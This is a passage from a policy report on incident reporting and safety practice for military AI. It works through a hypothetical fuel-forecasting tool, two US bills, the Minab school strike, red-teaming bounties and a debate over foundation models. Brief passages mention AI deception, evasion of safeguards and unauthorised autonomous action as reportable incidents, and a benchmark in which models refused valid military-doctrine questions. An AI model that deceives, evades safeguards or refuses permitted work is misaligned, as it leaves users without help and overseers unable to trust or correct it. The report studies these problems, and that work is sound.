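| Contractor cyber report | Only after an intrusion | Only after an intrusion | Only after an intrusion | Only after an intrusion |
| Civilian-harm assessment | No | No | Only if it harms civilians | Only if it harms civilians |
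| After-action review | Probably | Unlikely | Very likely | Almost certainly |
| Section 1501 | Probably | Probably, if the harm could have been significant | Yes, if someone links the loss to the tool | Yes, if someone links the failure to the tool |
| Gillibrand's bill | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly |

When the convoy is only delayed, the after-action review is the only existing channel likely to catch the error. The civilian rules wouldn't do much better, since neither the AI Act nor SB 53 would require a retailer to report that a filling station had run dry for 19 hours. But Packhorse's maker would still hear about it, because the station's manager would complain the next morning, and the maker could then look at the data.

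Suppose an officer notices that the stock figure looks too high, phones the site and orders the fuel in time. The officer has found the fault before it did any harm, but has solved the immediate problem and has a convoy to get moving. Officers aren't required to report such faults through any existing channel, so the next site gets the same bad forecast.

If a driver making up lost time overturns a $300,000 truck, that is a Class C mishap. Investigators will ask about speed, sleep and road conditions. They may also ask why the convoy was late, which could lead them to Packhorse. But if enemy fire destroys the same truck while it waits for fuel, the army records a combat loss and does not investigate it as a mishap, even though the forecast contributed at least as much to the loss.

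If the delay causes a whole operation to fail, the commander will probably order an inquiry. Its members will have to work out how far the forecast, rather than the weather, the enemy or the plan, caused the failure. They can do so only if someone kept the stock count Packhorse used and the order it proposed. Their report will probably be secret. Inquiries are more likely after serious failures, but their findings are also harder for anyone outside the command to read.

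### Section 1501

A provision in the House defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create a reporting channel specifically for AI incidents. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that no federal programme now monitors such incidents comprehensively. The House passed the bill with this provision in July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The details here come from the May 2026 subcommittee text published by the House Armed Services Committee.

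Section 1501 would require prompt reports of any event in which an AI system

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- materially degrades mission performance or reliability, in real use or a realistic test;
- operates in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

The last item covers near misses, so the officer's phone call about the fuel could count. The section also covers vulnerabilities, which include any "systemic issue" that could materially affect a mission. Packhorse's treatment of missing reports as zeros would fit that description before any site ran out of fuel.

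The word "causes" may be hard to apply to a tool that only advises. An official could blame the late fuel on the planner who approved the order, or on the incomplete records. The wording on degraded performance and systemic issues makes that argument harder to sustain, but not impossible.

The Secretary of Defense would choose an official to receive the reports, look for patterns and issue alerts. That official would decide whether each case needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. This sorting matters because a single tool can make many errors. The busy tool in the earlier example made 100 wrong recommendations a week, or about 5,200 a year. Most would concern things like filters and wouldn't meet the test of significant harm, but somebody would have to decide which did.

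A department-wide case would bring the strongest remedy. The department would have to write a corrective plan, and the tool could not stay in operational use until someone had checked that the plan's measures were in place. Because this amounts to a temporary stop, officials may be tempted to put inconvenient cases in a lower category.

Troops, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at every level could use a protected process for reporting in good faith. The department could not retaliate against them "on the basis of that report alone". *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* notes that this may protect contractors less than they would like, because a programme office could still end a contract over the fault that the report revealed. The alert also warns that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models if every weakness might be reported.

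The programme would need a way to share logs, system data and model information when an analysis needed them. This could fix one of the worst problems in the fuel example, since the person who sees the late delivery rarely has the software's records. Congress's defence committees would get an annual report from 2027 to 2031 on the number of cases, the main trends and the corrective action taken. The report would have to be unclassified, though it could have a classified annex, but the text doesn't require the department to publish it.

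Under the section, the Secretary must "require prompt reporting", but the text doesn't specify who must report, set a deadline in days or provide a penalty for failing to report. The department would have to settle all of this in its own rules.

### The Gillibrand bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on the Senate's armed services committee, has proposed the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would impose duties on companies that develop or provide frontier models to the department, meaning large models that the Secretary designates as having significant national security relevance. The department would write the duties into new contracts and add them to existing ones within 90 days of the law's passage.

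A supplier would have 72 hours from discovery to report stolen model weights, espionage by a foreign adversary, a compromised supply chain or tampering with data and safeguards. It would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or "materially concerning" behaviour that it had not previously disclosed. Such behaviour includes deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action and greater skill at hacking. The Secretary could add other incidents.

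Each report would describe what happened, which model it affected, the possible effect on missions and the steps taken so far. The report would go to the under secretary for research and engineering, and then to the contracting officer, the Pentagon's AI and information offices, the National Security Agency's AI security centre and Cyber Command, among others. The armed services committees would receive a notice within seven days of the department getting a report or discovering a covered incident itself, much faster than the annual summary under section 1501.

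The bill is mainly about security and is poorly suited to forecasts that are simply wrong. Packhorse's demand model is probably not a frontier model, so its maker would have no duty to report errors. The company behind the language model in Packhorse's chat window might have such a duty. If it found that the model systematically counted deliveries twice, it could regard this as behaviour that poses a significant risk to operations. But it would first have to discover the error, and it can't observe the classified copy in use.

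Another part of the bill deals with "high-consequence" uses of AI. Its definition mentions "mission-critical logistics and sustainment", but logistics isn't on the list of uses that the Secretary must designate. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, also omits logistics and lists the designated uses as nuclear weapons, lethal targeting, domestic surveillance and cyber operations.

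The Secretary could still designate a theatre fuel tool, because the bill allows this where a malfunction risks major mission failure. The tool would then need senior approval, realistic tests, logs and continuous monitoring before operational use. The department would normally tell Congress 15 days before first deploying that category of tool, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The tool's users would also need a procedure for passing strange outputs to someone else for review. For a fuel tool, that procedure would probably be more useful than all the supplier's reporting duties.

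### What both proposals leave out

Neither proposal requires the department to tell a tool's maker about a fault. Section 1501 would let officials share lessons "as appropriate", but the maker of Packhorse might never hear that missing reports become zeros. Its other military customers and the retailer would then keep using a tool with the same fault. Under the Gillibrand bill, information goes from the supplier to the department, but in this case the department has the information and the supplier needs it.

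Neither bill creates an independent investigator. The department would examine its own failures, or suppliers would report theirs, and no outside body would have a right to the records. The bills also impose no duty to publish.

People can report only the errors they notice. If Packhorse orders too much fuel every week, no convoy stops and no one complains, although each extra delivery puts a crew at risk. Someone has to routinely compare forecasts with actual consumption to find that error. The monitoring that the Gillibrand bill requires for designated uses might include this comparison, but section 1501 relies only on reports.

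### What happened at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports a death toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The strike is a targeting case, but it involved Maven, a platform the US military also uses for logistics, and the error began with an out-of-date record.

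Within two weeks, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had picked the target. Former military officials instead blamed people, who they said had given Maven outdated data. Press accounts based on a Bloomberg investigation later reported that Pentagon investigators had found several causes, including over-reliance on AI.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that an analyst flagged changes to the site in 2019, but entered them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Seven years later, that database still listed the site as military. Officials also described cuts to civilian protection staff and time pressure, with more than 1,000 targets struck in the first day.

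The claim about AI is narrower than many headlines suggest. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't. If this account is right, those staff showed automation bias. Palantir, Maven's maker, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

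The evidence that the record was out of date is fairly strong, because satellite images show the school walled off from the base years earlier. The evidence for over-reliance on Maven comes from officials describing an unpublished inquiry. There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned, and it is unclear from the accounts how much Maven influenced the choice of this target.

The full report could settle more of this. In October, officials said that it had been nearly complete for months, while advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold it until after the November elections. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* had already cited a CNN report of a delayed intelligence review. The House defence bill would give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. But the Pentagon said in October that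 the investigation was still under way, so the 30 days might not have started even if the provision became law.

Minab was also a failure to pass on a warning. An analyst had noticed the problem but recorded it where the people choosing targets would not see it. A supply officer who records Packhorse's error in the unit's own notes does much the same thing.

After the attack became public, Palantir built tools to recheck intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a source in the Bloomberg account. If a supply tool's failure stayed secret, its maker would have no such publicity to prompt changes.

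### Secrecy, blame and learning

The military has good reasons to keep incident reports secret. An opponent who reads that a particular site ran out of fuel on a particular night can work out where to attack, and one who has a list of a tool's weaknesses can work out how to exploit them. But much of what others need to learn isn't secret. The sentence "Packhorse counts a missing daily report as zero consumption" includes no place, date or stock level, and it is enough for the maker to start looking for the fault. An opponent could exploit that sentence too, so the army might share it with the maker and other users first, and publish it later or not at all.

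Fear of blame may suppress more reports than secrecy does. A planner who approved a late order shares responsibility for it, and a commander who reports that a fuel site ran dry admits to a failure in the unit. Confidential aviation reporting addresses this by offering people protection in return for an honest account. The military already does the same when it protects testimony in safety investigations, so confidential reporting about AI would have a precedent.

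An inquiry that sets blame aside doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from it. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers from a logistics command at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The public accounts mention no AI tool, but they show how a military inquiry can disappoint the people it affects. The inquiry aimed to establish the facts rather than look for wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. Its report runs to nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them blank. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) finds little in it about what the Army should improve, though the redacted pages may contain more.

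Some soldiers had warned that the port was poorly defended. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that one of the wounded, Maj. Stephen Ramsbottom, took his complaint to Congress in November and asked for an outside investigation. Whether or not he is right about who was at fault, a promise not to punish anyone is of little use to a soldier who has already raised a concern and believes nobody acted on it.

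Confidential reporting also can't show the families of the dead who was responsible, which is why the protections for pilots don't cover accidents and why the military runs separate disciplinary inquiries. It works best for the officer who caught the error in time. That officer has done nothing to be punished for and needs only a quick way to report and some confidence that the report won't be held against the unit.

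Anonymity is harder to protect in a small unit, because a commander can often guess who wrote an unsigned report. Pilots trust the aviation scheme partly because NASA, which runs it, neither employs nor licenses them. A military version for classified systems would need staff with security clearances who are outside the reporter's chain of command and have no stake in the tool's success. Section 1501 leaves the choice of official to the Secretary of Defense, who could pick the Pentagon office that promotes the use of AI.

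## Which civilian safety practices carry over to military use?

An army can adopt civilian safety practices even where no civilian law requires them. Whether they still work depends on the conditions they rely on. Civilian practices tend to rely on publicly available results, fairly stable conditions, access for an independent party, a way for people who notice faults to complain, or someone with the power to withdraw the product. War and secrecy affect some of these more than others. For example, an army can withdraw its own software faster than any regulator could, but secrecy prevents it from publishing a list of the sites that ran out of fuel.

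The last column of the table separates what an American defence organisation has publicly reported doing from what people have only recommended.

| Practice | What it presupposes | Does that hold in military use? | Adaptation needed | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and data documentation | The writer knows the use, and users can read the document | Partly | The army adds its own page on military use | CDAO's toolkit includes it |
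| Version control | Someone can identify every copy | Yes, often better than in civilian use | Record settings and stored data too | Recommended |
| Logging | Someone with access reads the logs | Yes, inside the network | Keep the inputs and name a cleared reader | Documented for Claude Gov's risk scores |
| Drift monitoring | A stable environment and quick feedback | Mainly in peacetime depots | Check locally against physical stock | Recommended |
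| Staged release | Early users resemble later ones and can complain | Partly | Approve each new setting separately | Documented for Maven's purchases |
| Adversarial testing | Testers with access | Yes | Use fictional data or cleared testers | Documented |
| Outside audit | An independent party with access | Rarely | Use cleared assessors from outside the programme | Documented for management, not for model errors |
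| Publication of results | Public disclosure | Mostly not | Publish the fault without place, date or stock level | Documented in part |
| User training | Time to practise | Mostly | Teach how the tool fails, and practise without it | Training on failures is recommended |
| Recall or shutdown | The power to withdraw, and something to fall back on | The power exists, but the fallback may not | Withdraw in stages and rehearse the fallback | Documented for Claude, over a contract dispute |

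### Records that somebody reads

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how its maker tested it and where it fails. A data card does the same for a dataset. CSIAC's *The DoDs Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a set of slides from a Pentagon-sponsored information centre, includes both among the department's documentation tools, along with a list of common failures.

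The maker of Packhorse could state in a model card that the forecasting model was trained on three years of filling-station sales. This information is not secret and would be useful to an army. But the maker doesn't know how the army uses the tool, so the army has to add that its own data contain no wartime demand, and keep that addition on the classified network if necessary.

Version control is easier for an army than for most retailers, because nobody can change the copy on a classified network without approval. Browne and Bailey list it among the things a programme should have before fielding. The army has to record the settings as well as the version number, because if one unit cuts Packhorse's fuel reserve from 5,000 litres to 2,000, the same version will give it different orders.

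The army should log the stock count Packhorse used, the forecast it made, the order it proposed and any change the planner made. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want decision-support tools to keep readable records of their reasoning, and makers to declare where they can't explain a model's output. A chat model can write out its reasoning, though the text may not match how it reached the answer. Packhorse's forecasting model produces no such text.

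Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, illustrate the value of these records with two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94 per cent accuracy. The first introduced the model in a randomised order, records when doctors overrule it, watches for declining performance and keeps an audit trail. The second has only the accuracy figure. They argue that only the first hospital can justify its decision to keep using the model.

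Of all the civilian practices, logging probably loses the least when it moves to military use. If planners at one supply depot reject a third of the software's fuel orders while planners elsewhere reject hardly any, either the software is wrong about that depot or its planners need help. An army can discover this from its own logs without showing them to outsiders.

### The Pentagon's toolkit

CDAO has packaged several of these practices into a toolkit for project teams. It announced the first version in November 2023 (CDAO, *Responsible AI Toolkit*, 2023), and a version for generative AI followed in December 2024 (CDAO, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024).

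The toolkit is a voluntary self-evaluation. Its main assessment, SHIELD, has six activities. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists them as setting foundations, turning them into working requirements, improving, evaluating, logging and continuous monitoring. The team writes short "statements of concern" about risks and plans how to reduce each one. For Packhorse, a good statement would be "The model may treat a missing report as zero consumption." The team could then test for that fault before any site ran out of fuel, but someone has to think of the fault first.

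A risk guide provides questions to support the assessment. CDAO says these are not "go/no-go criteria", so a bad answer does not stop a project. CDAO's *RAI Tools List* gives about 70 open-source tools as examples. Staff must still get these tools approved before using them.

CDAO now also calls the product the AI Assurance Toolkit and describes it in almost the same words, but without the earlier reference to "ethical considerations". The omission matters little for a supply tool, because the checks on data and performance are the useful part. The bigger weakness is that the team that wants to field the tool also grades it. The toolkit's contents are public, but evidence that it has changed or stopped a project is much harder to find.

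### Inviting people to break the model

Adversarial testing has the best public record in defence. The Pentagon has paid outside hackers to find security flaws in its software since 2016, when it launched the federal government's first bug bounty. The US Digital Service's *Hacking the Pentagon* reports that hundreds of hackers have taken part and that the Pentagon gave security researchers a permanent, lawful way to report flaws in its public websites.

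CDAO then applied the idea to AI. From 29 January to 27 February 2024, it ran a bounty for people who could find bias and other unknown risks in language models, beginning with open-source chatbots. Two firms, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, oversaw it, and CDAO planned a second, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). CDAO later called a cash-bounty exercise that spring "valuable" in a release carried by OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, but that praise is not evidence that the exercise worked.

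In a better-documented pilot, CDAO and the non-profit Humane Intelligence invited military clinicians and healthcare analysts to test three well-known language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. The more than 200 participants reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, some related to patients' demographics, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*.

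That is about four findings per person, which shows that people who know the work can find problems quickly. The count doesn't give an error rate, because outsiders don't know how many conversations the participants had or how many findings were serious. The department also declined to name the models, so a hospital that uses one of the three can't tell whether the findings apply to it. CDAO promised a playbook for other parts of the department and test questions for judging future products, which could be more useful than the count.

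The best idea to copy from the medical pilot is its use of fictional patients. Real records would have limited who could take part, and invented ones tested the same skill. An army could invent a brigade, its depots and a map of a fictional country, then ask experienced supply clerks to make Packhorse fail. Retired clerks and those without a security clearance could take part. The clerks would probably find the missing-report fault within a day, since they routinely deal with late reports. Cleared testers would still have to check how the tool behaves with real stock data and real plans.

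### From the warehouse to the theatre

Companies often release software to a few customers, wait for complaints and then release it to more. This works when the first customers resemble the later ones. If the army uses Packhorse in 50 peacetime warehouses for six months and none runs out of supplies, it has a good reason to install the software in a 51st, but it has learned very little about how Packhorse would perform in a theatre under attack.

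An army should define the stages of a rollout by conditions as well as by numbers of users. Packhorse could start in warehouses, move to an exercise with a jammed network, and then go to a deployed unit whose planners keep ordering by hand while they compare results. Each move would need separate approval. The clerks at each stage also need to be able to complain to someone who can delay the next one, because otherwise the stages only slow down the installation.

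Maven's purchasing officials also bought in stages, giving several vendors fairly small contracts and testing their products before committing to larger contracts, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The department's demand for new models within 30 days of public release leaves little time for such stages.

### An audit by cleared assessors

Outside audits are harder to transfer, because the outsider has to see secret records. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more detailed civilian procedures. It uses "audit" for a check of a system's results, usually after release, and "assurance" for a broader review that also examines how people built and run the system and suggests improvements. The researchers tried their procedure on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating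 housing assistance, then interviewed six experts. The evidence is early, since the researchers ran both trials themselves, and neither system was military.

Suppose three assessors with security clearances spend a month on Packhorse. Following this procedure, they first write down who is responsible for each stage. The maker trained the model, the programme office bought it, each depot enters its data and a planner approves the orders. Before looking at any code, the assessors ask who deals with missing reports. The maker says the depots do, and the depots say the software does, so no one has taken responsibility for them.

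They then interview people at each stage, including a convoy driver. A driver has no regulator to write to and may never have heard of Packhorse, but knows which sites keep running short.

Next they check the orders themselves. If the fault affects 5 per cent of site-weeks, and they pick 60 site-weeks at random, the chance that at least one contains the fault is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

They need the raw reports from each site, because the order looks correct if they start from Packhorse's own estimate of daily use. They don't need to read every order. Finally, they write a secret report that names the sites and a shorter one, for the maker and every other user, that describes only the fault.

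Clearance makes access possible, but the assessors would not be independent if the programme office paid them, chose the 60 site-weeks and decided which rooms they entered. An office outside the programme should do these things instead, and the assessors should be able to tell Congress's defence committees if someone refuses them a record. Many people with the right clearances also work for defence contractors, so the outside office would have to check for conflicts of interest. Secret information is also divided into compartments, so an assessor who can see the depot's records may be barred from seeing the campaign plan. That assessor could confirm that Packhorse calculated the order correctly but would not know whether the plan needed twice as much fuel.

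Two partial precedents show that outsiders can get access. The department has standing contracts with outside security firms, and GAO staff consulted a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to choose cases for their purchasing audit. But the security firms look for security flaws in software and GAO mostly examines management, so neither is a precedent for cleared outsiders measuring how often a supply tool is wrong.

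### Drift monitoring on a disconnected network

Drift means that a model becomes less reliable as conditions change from those in its training data. It is easy to detect at the retailer because every morning the maker receives the previous day's sales, compares them with Packhorse's forecasts and investigates if the gap grows.

When Packhorse runs on a classified network, its maker receives no data from it. If an opponent jams communications in the region, the army's programme office receives none either, so the check has to run on site, on the same computer as Packhorse.

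A monitor that compares Packhorse's estimates with recorded averages would miss the most important fault, which is underestimating fuel use when reports are missing. At the fuel site with three missing reports, Packhorse estimated daily use at about 5,700 litres instead of 10,000. That estimate would match the recorded average exactly, because both come from the same incomplete records.

A better check compares reported consumption with the fall in the tank's stock. Suppose the tank held 100,000 litres last Monday, holds 30,000 today and received no delivery. The site has used 70,000 litres, but its consumption reports add up to only 40,000. It used the other 30,000 on the three days missing from the reports. A spreadsheet can do this subtraction without a network. The check would reveal the shortage just soon enough, since the site has three days of fuel left and a delivery takes three days.

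War makes forecast errors harder to interpret. Suppose fighting doubles the site's fuel consumption to 20,000 litres a day. The monitor detects that actual use is far above the forecast, but its readings don't show whether the model is out of date or a battle has begun. At first this doesn't matter, because the planner needs more fuel either way and can enter 20,000 litres by hand, which raises the reorder point from 35,000 to 65,000 litres.

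When the connection returns, each site can send its code, the week, the forecast and the actual use in a short radio message, or an officer can carry them on a disk. If one site's forecast was far off, there was probably fighting nearby, but if 40 sites' forecasts were off in the same direction, the programme office should suspect the model. The office would then need a retrained version and a new approval, so planners might have to use their own figures for months.

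This design is a worked example because public accounts of military drift monitoring on disconnected networks are lacking. Browne and Bailey recommend continuous monitoring after fielding, and officials at several agencies told GAO it was necessary, but their support doesn't show that a unit under fire would keep monitoring.

### Withdrawing a tool in mid-operation

Civilian regulators and manufacturers recall products on the assumption that a product does less harm when nobody uses it. This is true of a faulty heater but may be false for a supply tool in the middle of an operation.

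Suppose Packhorse handles 120 orders a day for a brigade, and on the tenth day of fighting a clerk discovers a fault that makes 5 per cent of them wrong, or six a day, but nobody knows which six. The brigade's four planners last ordered by hand two years ago, when each order took 15 minutes and together they could finish 128 in an eight-hour day. They are now out of practice and need 40 minutes per order, so they can finish only 48 a day.

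If the commander switches Packhorse off, 72 orders a day don't go out. Leaving it on does less harm, even with six bad orders. The commander could have switched it off easily if the planners had stayed in practice.

The commander has better options than leaving Packhorse fully on or shutting it off. If 40 of the 120 daily orders are for fuel and ammunition, the planners can do those by hand and let Packhorse continue with filters and office supplies. They could return to an earlier version without the fault, if someone kept a copy and its approval still stands. If they know the cause, they can block only the orders for sites with missing reports. Each option requires preparation, such as listing which orders matter most and giving an officer authority to make the change at night.

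Under the President's June memorandum, the maker needs prior approval to do any of this, but it can send a warning if it hears of the fault.

Browne and Bailey want every programme to have a fallback or a "kill switch". The example suggests that a kill switch is of little use without a fallback. An army has to rehearse the fallback regularly. One day a month without Packhorse would take about 5 per cent of the planners' working time. It is unknown whether that is enough practice to keep them at 15 minutes per order, but the army could find out by timing them.

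User training would help in military use too. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend teaching operators, commanders and technical staff how decision-support tools fail. Armies are better placed than most companies to provide this training, since they already spend much of peacetime on exercises.

The department can order a large withdrawal of AI products, as it did when it told its offices to remove Anthropic's, but it gave them 180 days. A brigade that finds an error on the tenth day of fighting would need to act much sooner.

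### Lessons that nobody writes down

Some adaptations are possible only if the buyer wrote them into the contract. An April 2026 GAO report examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements. Four were Department of Defense purchases: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, a targeting aid for Army vehicles, and the Army's AI infrastructure project. None is a logistics tool, but the problems GAO found aren't specific to weapons.

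Maven began without well-defined requirements because the department wanted the capability quickly. Officials found they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliveries as a result, and they are adding performance measures to later contracts. An army that bought Packhorse without stating a limit on empty fuel sites would have the same problem, because the maker could deliver what it had promised and still leave the trucks without fuel.

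FEMA, the federal emergency agency, used an existing contract to buy an AI planning aid in time for a deadline. The contract did not let the agency require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. Drift monitoring on a classified network would fail for the same reason if the contract gave the army no right to the necessary data. Officials at the Army infrastructure project said that buyers tend to budget for training a model but overlook the cost of supporting it afterwards.

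Other agencies could learn from these AI purchases, but GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from them. The veterans' department dropped a tool for spotting suicide risk because the improvement didn't justify the cost. Nobody recorded the lessons, although the department had other AI projects on suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere.

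The White House budget office had told agencies to share these lessons through an online repository. Officials at all four agencies said they weren't prepared to, because their own policies didn't require them to collect the lessons. The Pentagon had also planned since 2022 to give its buyers a kit with standard clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights, but was reportedly still developing the kit in September 2025.

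GAO recommended that each agency require its staff to collect and share lessons, and all four agreed. This is one of the easiest practices to carry over to military use. For example, sharing a contract clause that gives the buyer daily forecasts and actual consumption figures reveals nothing about a campaign. Officials may have to keep the details of a failure out of a shared repository for secrecy, but that doesn't explain why they fail to record the clause that would have prevented it.

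### What civilian AI could borrow

Civilian developers could also learn from military practice. System-safety engineering means looking for hazards in a design before they cause an accident. The Pentagon's 2012 standard for it, MIL-STD-882E, covers far more than AI, and its method is simple enough to apply to a chatbot.

Engineers list the hazards and rate each one for severity and likelihood, which together determine its level of risk. A catastrophic hazard could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cause at least $10 million in losses. A critical hazard could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal hazard could cause at least one lost working day or $100,000 in losses, and anything smaller is negligible.

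| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Before the system exposes anyone to a hazard, a named official must accept the remaining risk. Under Pentagon acquisition policy, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk goes to a programme executive officer, and a high risk goes to the service's top acquisition official. A user representative must also formally agree to serious and high risks.

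In a theatre, the missing-reports fault could strand a crew under fire, which is catastrophic. If engineers expect this occasionally, the risk is high and someone near the top of the Army must sign for it. If the maker changes Packhorse so that it stops and prompts the user about missing reports, the likelihood might fall to remote and the risk to serious. In a home warehouse, the same fault delays some filters. Even if that happens frequently, the risk is medium and the programme manager can sign. The same code needs approval at different levels because the hazard depends on how it is used.

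The standard also ranks the remedies. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, then reduce it by changing the design, then add safety devices, then warnings, and only then rely on procedures and training. Civilian chatbots often depend on remedies near the bottom of this ranking, such as a small-print warning that the model can make mistakes. Much military oversight of decision-support tools does too, because having a planner check every order is a procedure.

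Civilian developers could adopt at least two practices from this. The first is to rate hazards separately for each use instead of giving a model a single safety score. The second is to keep the contractor who built a system from deciding whether its remaining risk is acceptable. By contrast, under AI companies' own frameworks for severe risks, the company both sets the limit and judges whether its model stays within it.

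In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) trace the separation between measuring risk and accepting it to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists measure the risk and society decides how much to tolerate. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide how much is tolerable.

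Starr's argument is also a reason not to copy the military version in full. He observed that military organisations tend to judge risk more by the welfare of the institution than by the welfare of the individual. A general who accepts a high risk does so on behalf of soldiers who can't refuse it. In a civilian equivalent, whoever signs would need the backing of a regulator or a legislature.

The standard is also hard to apply to learned models. Its appendix suggests, as an example, that "improbable" mean a probability of less than one in a million. By the method in the section on testing, showing that a failure is that rare would take about three million independent trials without one. Such estimates are rarely possible for software, so the standard adds a rating of how much control the program has and requires less rigour when a person can weigh the output before acting. Advisory tools therefore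 get lighter treatment, much as they do under the weapons directive. Engineers who apply the standard to Packhorse should ask how often planners actually weigh its output.

### Are commercial models good enough for defence?

The sharpest disagreement is about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and her co-authors doubt that commercial foundation models can meet defence standards. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) concludes that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI from them altogether. Khlaaf and West argue that "many AI systems" would count as unsafe for military use under established safety engineering.

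Their best evidence is about security. Just by sending a model questions, attackers can work out whether a particular record was in its training data, extract some of that data, or use the answers to train a copy. Many military models are adapted from commercial ones that anybody can use, so an opponent could look for weaknesses in the public version at leisure. That applies to Packhorse's chat window even if the army's copy runs on a closed network.

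Khlaaf and colleagues also warn that personal data in commercial models could help an adversary find and track people. This risk matters greatly for surveillance and targeting, their main subject, but much less for logistics tasks such as supplying diesel.

Engineers in safety-critical fields test a system against narrow claims that could be proved false. Khlaaf and West say that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" while dropping much of the rigour. They also reject average human performance as the standard, because models fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. They are right that matching a clerk's performance doesn't make a tool safe, but an army choosing between the two still needs to know which makes fewer serious mistakes.

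The two papers use the history of nuclear safety, published attacks and known errors to make a good case that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to field a foundation model. They don't measure how a fielded supply tool performs or prove that no foundation model could ever pass.

Browne and Bailey are more optimistic about narrow systems. They ask whether a 5 per cent error rate is tolerable for the task, and expect the answer to differ between a tool that recommends and one that controls a weapon. Srivastava and Sah turn the same idea into a rule that an organisation should act only when its confidence exceeds a threshold set in advance, with a higher threshold for higher stakes. The same evidence could then justify using Packhorse for filters but not for a campaign. Neither paper tests the approach on a military system, and Browne and Bailey accept that testing may take thousands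 of simulated missions and slow the fielding of a tool.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests language models on military doctrine and counts how often they refuse questions that are valid under it. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories. The paper concludes that a model with high civilian safety scores can be less useful to a military. These are old models, and some of the other models tested refused nothing, so the problem isn't inherent. The result is a good reason not to use civilian safety scores as evidence of military fitness, but a model that answers every question may still answer wrongly.

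Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and others argue that delay itself endangers troops, but the evidence they could cite is thin. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said traditional purchasing is too slow for AI, and leaders at the veterans' department said a contract can take two years. These interviews show that purchasing is slow, but not that safety checks cause the delay or that the delay leads to deaths.

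A better example is the Apache helicopter whose sensors detected a failing gearbox, possibly saving two lives. If the Army had spent another two years testing those sensors, the crew might have died. But the sensors added a warning to the inspections that mechanics already did. If they had missed the fault, the crew would have been no worse off than without them, as long as the mechanics kept inspecting. Packhorse replaces the planners' calculations, so when it fails, there may be no other check to catch the error. The case for fielding a tool quickly is much stronger when it adds a check than when it replaces a person's work.

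Khlaaf's criticism also applies more to Packhorse's chat window than to its forecasting model. The forecasting model isn't a foundation model, and the army can test it against a claim such as "no more than one empty site per 1,000 site-weeks in peacetime". But a planner can ask the chat window anything, so nobody can write one claim that covers every answer. The army could limit the window to finding stock records and showing the planner where each number came from, and use ordinary software for the arithmetic. The window would then be less impressive in a demonstration, but an assessor could check it.
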